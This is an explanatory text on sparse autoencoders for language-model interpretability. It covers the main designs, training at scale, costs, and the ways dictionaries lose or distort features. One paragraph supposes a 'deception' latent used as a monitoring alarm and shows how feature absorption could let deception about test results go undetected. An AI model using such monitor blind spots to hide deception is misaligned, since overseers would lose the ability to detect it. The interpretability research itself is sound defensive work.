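**TopK.** *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 at k, and the loss is only the squared error. Without the penalty, there is no λ to tune and nothing pushes the strengths down. On GPT-2 small, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than L1 autoencoders with the same number of active latents, and the gap grew with dictionary size.

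TopK gives a comma as many latents as a rare technical term, which Gao and colleagues themselves called likely suboptimal. A badly chosen k can also sharply reduce the number of features it recovers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of them at k = 20 and only 23.4 per cent at k = 50.

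**BatchTopK**, a variant from Bussmann and colleagues, limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. For a batch of B tokens, it keeps the k × B largest values in the whole batch, so some tokens get more than k latents and others fewer (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). During training, whether a latent stays active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the data has to replace the ranking. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and on Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters.

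**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own threshold θ. A value above θ passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. Suppose a latent's value is about 1 when its feature is present and about 0.3, from interference, when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets the 0.3 through. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes it but also reduces the 1 to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the interference and leaves the 1 unchanged.

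The difficulty is learning the thresholds. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise L0 itself, so the loss for any one activation stays flat as θ changes and then jumps. Averaged over many activations, however, the loss does change smoothly:

∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | zᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) pᵢ(θᵢ)

In this formula, zᵢ is the latent's value before the threshold, pᵢ is its probability density, and Iᵢ is the reconstruction error that the latent prevents. A slight increase in θᵢ switches the latent off on tokens where it was only just active. On each of these tokens, the sparsity penalty falls by λ but the reconstruction becomes less accurate, and the threshold settles where the two effects balance. Training estimates the gradient from tokens where zᵢ falls within a narrow window around θᵢ. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

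Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and better than the gated version. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries both had more latents that fire on over a tenth of all tokens than gated dictionaries did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but there were fewer than 80 in a dictionary (less than 0.06 per cent).

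Since λ controls L0 only indirectly, some researchers penalise the distance from a target L0 instead. Training can still miss the target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, with noise in the encoder during training, a JumpReLU autoencoder with a target of 256 reached an L0 of only 122 and 203 in the two noisiest runs. L0 cannot drift like this with TopK. JumpReLU with the L0 penalty is still used, for example in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

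**Matryoshka.** These autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, change how the dictionary is organised. A researcher might choose sizes of 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 latents. The loss then adds up the reconstruction errors from the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and all 32,000:

L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − b_dec − Σᵢ≤ₘ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖² + sparsity penalty

where m runs over the chosen sizes. Any of the rules above can choose the active latents, and with TopK or BatchTopK the penalty drops out. Because the first 2,000 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, they tend to capture common, general features and leave the details to later ones. The aim is to stop general concepts from breaking up into narrow ones as dictionaries grow (the problems of splitting and absorption). The full dictionary gives up some accuracy in return, since its early latents have to serve every size at once. Lamsiyah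 and colleagues caution that a hierarchy learned in this way need not match the structure of language or the model's own mechanisms.

In their standard form, these designs all allow only positive strengths, so representing a direction and its opposite requires two latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes latents that can take either sign.

It is hard to say which of the newer types is best. They differ fairly little in reconstruction, and the differences may not matter much to someone reading the latents. In the JumpReLU study, five people rated 405 latents and found no type clearly easier to interpret than another. Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee better predictions. In the BatchTopK comparison with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, results were mixed on how much each type's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions.

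### Dead latents

Large dictionaries also waste latents. A latent is called dead if its value stays below the cutoff on every token, so that it contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't update them. Gao and colleagues, who counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, found that up to 90 per cent of a dictionary could die without preventive measures.

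Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling. Four times during training, they gave each latent that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps a new direction, copied from an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This helped, but it caused spikes in the loss.

Gao and colleagues used a gentler method, an auxiliary loss called AuxK. The autoencoder first computes its reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. The strongest dead latents on that input, typically 512 of them, then produce their own estimate ê of this error, and training minimises

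‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. The dead latents now receive a gradient, and it pushes them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary is missing. AuxK adds about 10 per cent to the cost of training. Gao and colleagues also started each latent with its encoder pattern parallel to its decoder direction, and with both measures only 7 per cent of latents were dead in their largest run, on GPT-4. The JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B had few dead latents without any resampling.

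### From latents to labels

Training produces numbered latents without names. To label one, researchers read the passages where it fires most strongly and look for something in common, as they do for neurons. A latent should be easier to label than a polysemantic neuron because it fires on few tokens and, ideally, for one reason.

Labeling thousands of latents by hand takes too long, so Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 write the labels. For each latent, they gave it 49 passages: ten where the latent fired most strongly, two from each of twelve bands of weaker activation, five chosen at random, and ten in which the top tokens appeared in other contexts. They also gave it the tokens that the latent made more or less likely to come next.

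They included the weaker bands because the strongest examples alone can make a latent look more specific than it is. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fires. Arabic script accounts for 98 per cent of the tokens when the latent fires strongly, but only 25 per cent when it barely fires. The label "Arabic script" is therefore doubtful for the weakest activations, though it suits the strong ones.

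### The 2023 demonstration

Bricken and colleagues popularised the method with a study of about the smallest language model that could test it. The model had one layer, with 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream of width 128. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations of those neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Of those latents, 168 never fired on 100 million test tokens, and another 292 fired less than once per million tokens.

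One member of the team scored 162 latents and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were which. On a scale up to 14, the median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, meaning he could not guess what a typical neuron represented. An outside rater would have been more convincing, but the gap is very large.

The Arabic latent passed several further tests. No single neuron served the same function, and at least 27 neurons contributed noticeably to the latent's direction. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The team trained another autoencoder on a second model that differed only in its random starting weights, and found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. The team also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token,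 and the team could make little sense of the others, so the richer latents from the original model were not just a product of patterns in the text.

The team tested how much of the MLP block the dictionary captured by replacing the neurons' activations with the reconstruction while the model ran. The dictionary recovered 79 per cent of the block's contribution to predicting text, and another with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 per cent. These figures look better than they are because the team measured them against a model with its MLP block switched off. They noted that a model trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP block could reach similar percentages.

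Nanda's replication, on a different one-layer model, also produced many interpretable latents. But more than half of the latents in his dictionary fired very rarely, and nearly all of these had the same encoder pattern, which he could not explain. Bricken and colleagues found a similar group of rare latents and suspected that training had created them. Larger dictionaries also kept revealing interpretable latents that fired more rarely, and even 131,072 latents, 256 for every neuron, did not seem to capture all the features of a one-layer model.

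## What it takes to train dictionaries on models above 10 billion parameters

The 2023 demonstration used a tiny language model. People who say that sparse autoencoders scale to models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters may mean that the training runs at all, that it covers every layer, or that the dictionaries are as good as those for small models. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. Much of the work is engineering, because a large model produces activations faster than anyone can easily store, sort or label them.

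### From text to labelled latents

Researchers first run the language model on text and save its activations, a step called harvesting. The model only has to read existing text, which is much faster than writing because it can read all the tokens of a passage in parallel but has to write new ones one at a time. Even so, reading is slow in the largest models with ordinary research code. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes harvesting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. At 100 tokens a second, the job would have taken about a year.

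Goodfire instead modified SGLang, open-source software for serving a model to many users at once. SGLang is fast because it merges unrelated passages into one batch, cuts long passages into chunks and splits the model across several GPUs (the processors that run it). As a result, it is not obvious which token each activation belongs to. The team copied each activation to a spare area of GPU memory so that the model never had to wait for a disk. Separate processes then moved it to disk and matched it to its token. One machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens a second, and ten machines finished in about six hours.

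Storage is the next bottleneck. Text stores each token as a single integer, but at a width of 8,192 and 16 bits per number, a token's activation takes up 16 kilobytes in every layer. Goodfire's harvest from one layer filled about 33 terabytes after compression. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger effort at Google DeepMind, with dictionaries at several sites in each layer (a site is one place where researchers read activations, such as the output of an MLP block). Storing 8 billion activations from one site in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 took about 110 terabytes, and the whole project took more than 20 petabytes.

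The alternative is to stream the activations, which means generating them, training on them immediately and then discarding them. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Storage is therefore cheaper for a team that trains several dictionaries on the same activations, as most do to compare levels of sparsity. Streaming suits a team that already knows its settings or lacks enough fast disks.

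The activations also need shuffling, since neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and a dictionary could pick up patterns that depend only on their order. Shuffling is easy when the data fit in memory, but Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes a case where the team had 100 terabytes of activations. Each shuffling job read the whole dataset to write out its own share. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, that would mean a thousand jobs reading 100 petabytes in total, and in practice the shuffle came to take days. In the method that replaced it, each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, a hundred files. Combining the first file from every job gives a random hundredth of the data. The team repeats the process until each set is small enough to shuffle in memory, and three passes are enough for a petabyte.

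Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only within blocks of about a million activations. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would add little, but did not check.

During training, small dictionaries can process activations faster than disks can supply them. On eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B processes a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, it needs 1.3 gigabytes per second and takes about a day to process 8 billion activations. The team therefore used shared servers that read each batch once and passed it to all the dictionaries being trained on the same site in the model.

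Memory is the first limit on training very large dictionaries. With 16 million latents and a width of 7,168, the encoder and decoder together hold about 230 billion numbers. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps a gradient and two running averages for each number. At 32 bits per number, the total is nearly 4 terabytes, far more than a single GPU can hold. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI split the work 512 ways to train a dictionary of this size on GPT-4. To keep that many processors busy, they used batches of 131,072 tokens, where earlier teams had used 2,048 or 4,096.

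After training, the team has to find passages for a labelling model to read. Anthropic searched 100 million tokens for examples of millions of latents. A table of every latent's value on every token would have at least 100 trillion entries, nearly all zero, so nobody stores it. Instead, each job processes a slice of the text and a slice of the dictionary, and keeps only the strongest examples and a random sample for each latent. Another pass merges the resulting lists. Anthropic added a further pass to collect the text surrounding the examples, because they are scattered across the whole dataset.

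### What it costs

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, give a simple estimate of the number of arithmetic operations:

operations ≈ 2ND + 6PD

N is the number of parameters in the language model, D the number of tokens and P the total number of parameters in the dictionaries. Running a network takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because computing the gradients takes twice as many operations as running the network. Only the dictionaries are trained here. For L layers of width d, with n latents in each, P = 2Ldn, because every latent has an encoder pattern and a decoder direction, each of length d. The estimate leaves out labelling and the part of attention that takes more computation per token as the text gets longer.

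Hu and colleagues calculate the compute needed to train dictionaries with 8,192 latents per layer on 380 million tokens, for a model with 7.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and a width of 3,584. The dictionaries have 2 × 28 × 3,584 × 8,192 ≈ 1.64 billion parameters. Running the model takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations and training the dictionaries about 3.7 × 10¹⁸. The sum, 9.5 × 10¹⁸, matches their figure.

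If a model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and each layer gets 65,536 latents (eight per dimension), the dictionaries hold 2 × 80 × 8,192 × 65,536 ≈ 86 billion parameters, more than the model itself. With 400 million tokens, running the model takes 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations and training the dictionaries takes 2.1 × 10²⁰, for a total of about 2.6 × 10²⁰. Other choices change this total greatly. The last column compares the total with the compute needed to train the model itself on 15 trillion tokens, about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

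| Dictionaries for the 70-billion-parameter model | Dictionary parameters | Operations | Share of model's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 65,536 latents, 400 million tokens | 1.1 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0009% |
| All layers, 65,536 latents each, 400 million tokens | 86 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.004% |
| All layers, 65,536 latents each, 8 billion tokens | 86 billion | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 0.08% |
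| All layers, 1 million latents each, 16 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2% |

Training the dictionaries takes more compute than running the model when P exceeds a third of N. Running the model takes nearly all the compute if dictionaries are trained on a single layer, but training the dictionaries takes most of it if they cover every layer. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the parameters active for each token, so collecting activations from such a model takes little compute for its size.

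Hu and colleagues trained adapters, sparse networks that imitate how fine-tuning changed a model's MLP blocks, on all 64 layers of a 32-billion-parameter model. Their extra loss terms raise the compute to 14ND + 12PD, or about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations if the width is 5,120. Training took 8 days and 9 hours on three H200 GPUs, so each GPU averaged about 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a tenth of its peak. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter example would take about 730 GPU-hours, or four days on eight GPUs, which a university group could afford.

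Labelling the latents may well take more compute than training the dictionaries. The example has 5.2 million latents. If a labelling model reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each, it reads about 10 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the dictionaries trained on. If the labelling model also has 70 billion parameters, this takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, more than five times as many as everything else combined. Using a smaller labelling model or labelling latents only when someone needs them would reduce this. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort all 229,000 latents of a 7-billion-parameter model's adapter into categories, but they scored labels for only a sample of 3,200 of the roughly one million latents in the larger adapter.

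### What the large runs covered

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained very large dictionaries on one layer of a commercial model. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Neither company has disclosed the size of its model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* then introduced two open dictionaries for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. A dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking followed.

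Other teams have covered every layer of smaller models. *Gemma Scope* does this for the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but includes only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, at three sites per layer, and adds transcoders (sparse imitations of MLP blocks). Google DeepMind (2025) announced it that December as a full suite for the model family. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, including a dense model with 27 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 35 billion.

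| Model | Parameters | Sites | Latents per dictionary | Tokens | Published compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | One layer | 16 million | 40 billion | Not given |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Undisclosed | One layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | Not given | Not given |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | Three layers | 131,000 | 8 billion | Over 20% of GPT-3's, for the whole suite |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | All layers, three sites each | 16,000 and 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers | Not given | Not given |
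| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | All 64 layers | 80,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion, about 3 billion active | All 40 layers | 32,000 and 128,000 | Not given | Not given |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | One layer | Not given | 3 billion | About 480 GPU-hours, harvest only |

The gaps make it hard to compare costs or repeat the work. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* points out that Qwen-Scope is also hard to reproduce because the Qwen team trained the dictionaries on its own unreleased text. The rival suite in that paper uses a public dataset, but the largest model it covers has 8 billion parameters.

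These runs show that the training works on at least one layer of a trillion-parameter model and that teams can cover every layer of dense models with 27 billion parameters. At Qwen3.5-27B's width of 5,120, one full set of dictionaries has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model. The compute formula does not rule out covering every layer of a larger model. Kimi K2 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, and uses about 32 billion parameters per token. Training a dictionary with 65,536 latents on 3 billion tokens at every layer would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or some 3,400 GPU-hours at the rate above. Storing the activations would take about 2 petabytes.

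Gemma Scope trained more than 2,000 dictionaries on models of modest size, covering several sparsity levels and using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each dictionary. This took about a fifth of the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, or more than 200 times the compute used in the 70-billion-parameter example.

### How large a dictionary has to be

A dictionary of 65,536 latents per layer may be far too small. Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, using the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary fails to reproduce. For GPT-4, with C the compute as a fraction of what it took to train GPT-4, the best error they could reach was

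error = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

The exponent is so small that ten times as much compute reduces the second term by only 18 per cent, and halving that term takes nearly 4,000 times as much. The first term does not shrink with more compute. It could reflect noise in the activations, or structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture.

Gao and colleagues thought this curve somewhat misleading, since a larger dictionary can lower the error just by offering more directions to choose from, and researchers want the latents rather than the reconstructions. They therefore also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving, and fitted a formula for that error using n, the number of latents, and k, the number active per token. With k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 42 per cent for 131,072 latents and, when extrapolated, 30 per cent for 16 million. The error levels off at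 20 per cent as the number of latents grows, or at 18 per cent with k = 128. They ran out of compute before the error of their actual 16-million-latent dictionary stopped improving.

Larger dictionaries also need more training text. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary took about 1.6 times as many tokens and three times as much compute. "Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" acknowledges that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because tokens grow more slowly than latents and each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. In Anthropic's runs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the loss also fell as a power of compute, and larger budgets were best spent by increasing the number of latents somewhat faster than the number of training steps.

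Templeton and colleagues devised a more concrete test of whether a dictionary is large enough. They checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, out of 100 to 200 in each category, had their own latent. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. They then had Claude describe those latents and asked a person whether any description singled out the concept.

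Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often the text mentioned it. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having one if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so this frequency was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. That dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, though Claude could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them.

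By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If each latent needs a fixed number of training examples, the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of latents, and compute grows with the square of that number. By extrapolation from the last row of the compute table, training a billion latents in each layer of the 70-billion-parameter model would take roughly 20,000 times as much compute as training the model itself. Templeton and colleagues gave no figure but also concluded that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model, and that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

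A dictionary with no latent for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other latents. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would together identify New York City. The team trained its dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's training data, so it is unclear whether a concept's chance of getting its own latent depends on how often it appears in the dictionary's training text or in Claude's. If it depends on the dictionary's, researchers could get latents for rare concepts by choosing text that mentions them often, though this would help mainly with dangers they already have in mind.

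### Making it cheaper

The largest proven saving comes from skipping multiplications by zero. A training step involves six matrix multiplications of equal size: the encoder and decoder passes, and four more for the gradients. Only the encoder pass has to compute every latent. The other five multiplications need only the few latents that are active. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called sparse kernels, that skip the inactive ones. They put the theoretical saving at up to six times, which would reduce 6PD to PD. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the total would fall from 2.6 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. At their largest scale, a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

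The encoder pass then takes most of the compute. Teams at OpenAI and Anthropic both suggested using a mixture-of-experts design, so that the encoder would compare each activation with only part of the dictionary, but neither team had implemented it yet.

Starting from a dictionary that already works also saves compute. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionaries they had trained on the base models. They also used single-layer dictionaries to initialize ones that span several layers, which take much more compute to train from scratch. At first, this produced many duplicates, because latents from different layers often represented nearly the same concept. They then went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar one in every later layer. The latents' directions changed during training but stayed fairly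 close to their starting points.

Those duplicates suggest that neighbouring layers could share more. Four layers could share one dictionary, or each layer's dictionary could start from its neighbour's. Sharing cuts the number of parameters to a quarter, but it saves compute only if the shared dictionary needs fewer activations from each layer, because training on all the activations from all four layers takes as much compute as training four separate dictionaries. Starting from a neighbour's dictionary saves compute only to the extent that training finishes sooner. Training dictionaries at fewer layers takes the least compute. For Gemma 3, the team trained its widest dictionaries at only four depths, 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model.

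### Whether quality holds

Dictionaries trained on very large models can contain good latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. Goodfire changed how DeepSeek R1 answered by strengthening individual latents, such as one for answering quickly, but this worked only after the model had written its usual opening words. These are selected examples, and a dictionary can contain many excellent latents while missing much of what the model represents.

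Hu and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons across model sizes. They had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to pick out new passages on which the latent fires. On the strongest examples, it was right 82 to 84 per cent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter adapter and about 80 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter one, where chance is 50. They also replaced the fine-tuned model's MLP blocks with those of the base model plus the larger adapter, and the result nearly matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy on reasoning tests. But an adapter only has to capture what fine-tuning changed, which is much easier than capturing everything the model computes. The larger adapters used fewer than one active latent per token on average.

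The evidence for full dictionaries is less encouraging. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of models built like GPT-4 and found that, with k fixed, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error less. Many latents, especially in GPT-4, fired on a mixture of things when the researchers looked at random examples instead of the strongest ones. In Anthropic's runs, the share of dead latents rose from about 2 per cent in the dictionary of 1 million latents to 35 per cent in the one of 4 million and 65 per cent in the one of 34 million. Better training can prevent most dead latents, as OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 showed. But when GPT-4 ran on that dictionary's reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the dictionary still lost a great deal of what GPT-4 uses.

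## What sparse dictionaries lose or distort

The dictionary that reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute also preserves 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's ability to predict text on the usual measure, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Both figures are correct, although they seem to contradict each other.

### How much damage the error does

The 98.2 per cent is a measure called loss recovered. Researchers compare the loss with the reconstructions in place, L_SAE, with the original model's loss, L_model, and with the loss when they set the layer's activations to zero, L_zero:

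loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, so the resulting loss, L_zero, is very high and almost any dictionary looks good by comparison. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a forum thread, argues that the measure therefore obscures how much performance the model loses. A reply in the thread gives plausible losses of 13 for the zeroed model, 3 with the dictionary and 2 for the original. The dictionary then recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91 per cent, of the loss, even though a rise from 2 to 3 would severely damage the model's performance.

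The rise in loss is also hard to judge by itself, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much training compute would produce an equally good model. Suppose the loss of a model family follows

L(C) = 1.7 + 0.3 C^(−0.15)

where C is compute as a fraction of what the original model used. At C = 1 the loss is 2. A loss of 3 corresponds to less than a ten-thousandth of the original compute. A dictionary that raised the loss only to 2.12 would recover 98.9 per cent on the usual measure, yet the result would match a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

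The conversion requires a loss curve for similar models of other sizes, which is often hard to find. Using published curves, Bushnaq guessed that most dictionaries reduce a model to between 1 and 10 per cent of its original compute, and knew of none that did better than the one for GPT-4. This was a rough extrapolation for a single dictionary at a single layer.

Some teams instead report the plain rise in loss, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* does for Qwen3-1.7B. Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the share of variance that the dictionaries explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions. Variance explained is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well the model predicts from a reconstruction.

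Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) still cited the GPT-4 figure when they proposed a remedy in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs*. They froze the dictionary and fine-tuned the language model to work better with it. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, reports that this reduced the performance loss by 30 to 55 per cent. But the dictionary then describes the adapted model, and an explanation of that model may not hold for the original. The performance loss also compounds when researchers replace several layers at once, as they often do to follow a computation through a model.

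### What the error is made of

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of the activations that dictionaries leave unexplained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for structure in it, using dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the matrix B that best predicts the reconstruction error e from the activation x. The prediction, Bx, is the linear error, and the remainder, e − Bx, is the nonlinear error.

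B predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15 to 72 per cent across dictionaries. It would have predicted almost none if the error were random noise. Missing latents would produce this result, because if the dictionary has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's direction whenever the feature is present, and a matrix can learn to extract it. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, but the error would then point in the same direction as the activation, whereas the predicted error was at about 60 degrees to it.

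As the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the linear error fell, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error hardly changed. If that trend continues, enlarging these dictionaries will never remove the nonlinear error. This fits the GPT-4 scaling curve, in which 9 per cent of the variance remained unexplained at any amount of compute. Larger and smaller dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

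The makeup of the nonlinear error is less clear. Engels and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder on each kind of error. The one for nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for linear error, and labels for its latents were about 5 percentage points less accurate. These gaps are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn. The nonlinear error still matters to the model's predictions, which improved when the team added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, roughly in proportion to the size of what they had added.

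### Splitting, absorption and composition

Even an accurate reconstruction can come from misleading latents, because training rewards the use of few latents, whatever they mean.

Splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Each may be easy to understand, but someone who wants to know whether the model represents base64 has to find all three. The number of latents also no longer measures how many concepts the model has.

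Absorption is more serious, because it makes a latent's label wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites an example in which a dictionary has a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general latent may then fail to fire on "lion".

A small example shows why training favours absorption. Let g be the direction for "starts with L" and s the direction for "lion", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation on "lamp" is g, and on "lion" it is g + s. If the dictionary has one latent for each direction, "lion" activates two latents with a total strength of 2. But if the lion latent takes the direction (g + s)/√2, it can reconstruct "lion" by itself with a strength of √2. The general latent can then use the encoder pattern g − s, which gives 1 on "lamp" and 0 on "lion". Both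 dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the second has a lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their strengths.

Absorption could be dangerous in a monitoring system. Suppose a team uses a latent labelled "deception" as an alarm, but when the deception is about test results, a more specific latent activates instead. The alarm would miss those cases, and the team could not detect the gap from the reconstruction error.

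Training can also merge independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent every combination, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can give each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. This is sparser, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for "blue".

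Oddly, for Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries of 65,000 latents for attention outputs recovered the model's performance less consistently than dictionaries of 16,000 at the same L0. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests feature splitting and absorption as possible causes but does not test for them.

### Circles and other curved features

Some features may not be single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that differed mainly in one thing, such as a day, an age, a temperature or a colour. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces (manifolds), with similar values close together. When the team gradually moved an activation from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly,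 so the model appears to use these shapes.

A dictionary can represent a circle in two ways. Four latents, pointing along the positive and negative halves of two axes, can reconstruct every point on it, or many latents can tile it, each firing on one short arc. For a circle of radius 1, the total strength of the latents averages 4/π, or about 1.27, with four latents and close to 1 with fine tiling, so fine tiling lowers the L1 penalty by about a fifth. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries tend to mix the two solutions, with many redundant latents firing at once. A person who inspects one of those latents sees only part of the circle and may never notice the whole.

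Tiling also uses up latents that could represent other things. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to give each feature i, with N latents in all. The choice minimises

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

where pᵢ is how often the feature occurs and Lᵢ is the loss on it. If every feature is a simple direction, one latent each is enough, and a growing dictionary adds features in order of frequency. This agrees with the pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

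Common manifolds can take latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Suppose a circle appears in one token in a hundred, and an extra latent would reduce the loss on it by a thousandth. The average reduction is 1 in 100,000. A latent that removed all the loss on a feature found once in 10 million tokens would reduce the average loss by only a hundredth as much, so training uses the latent for the circle.

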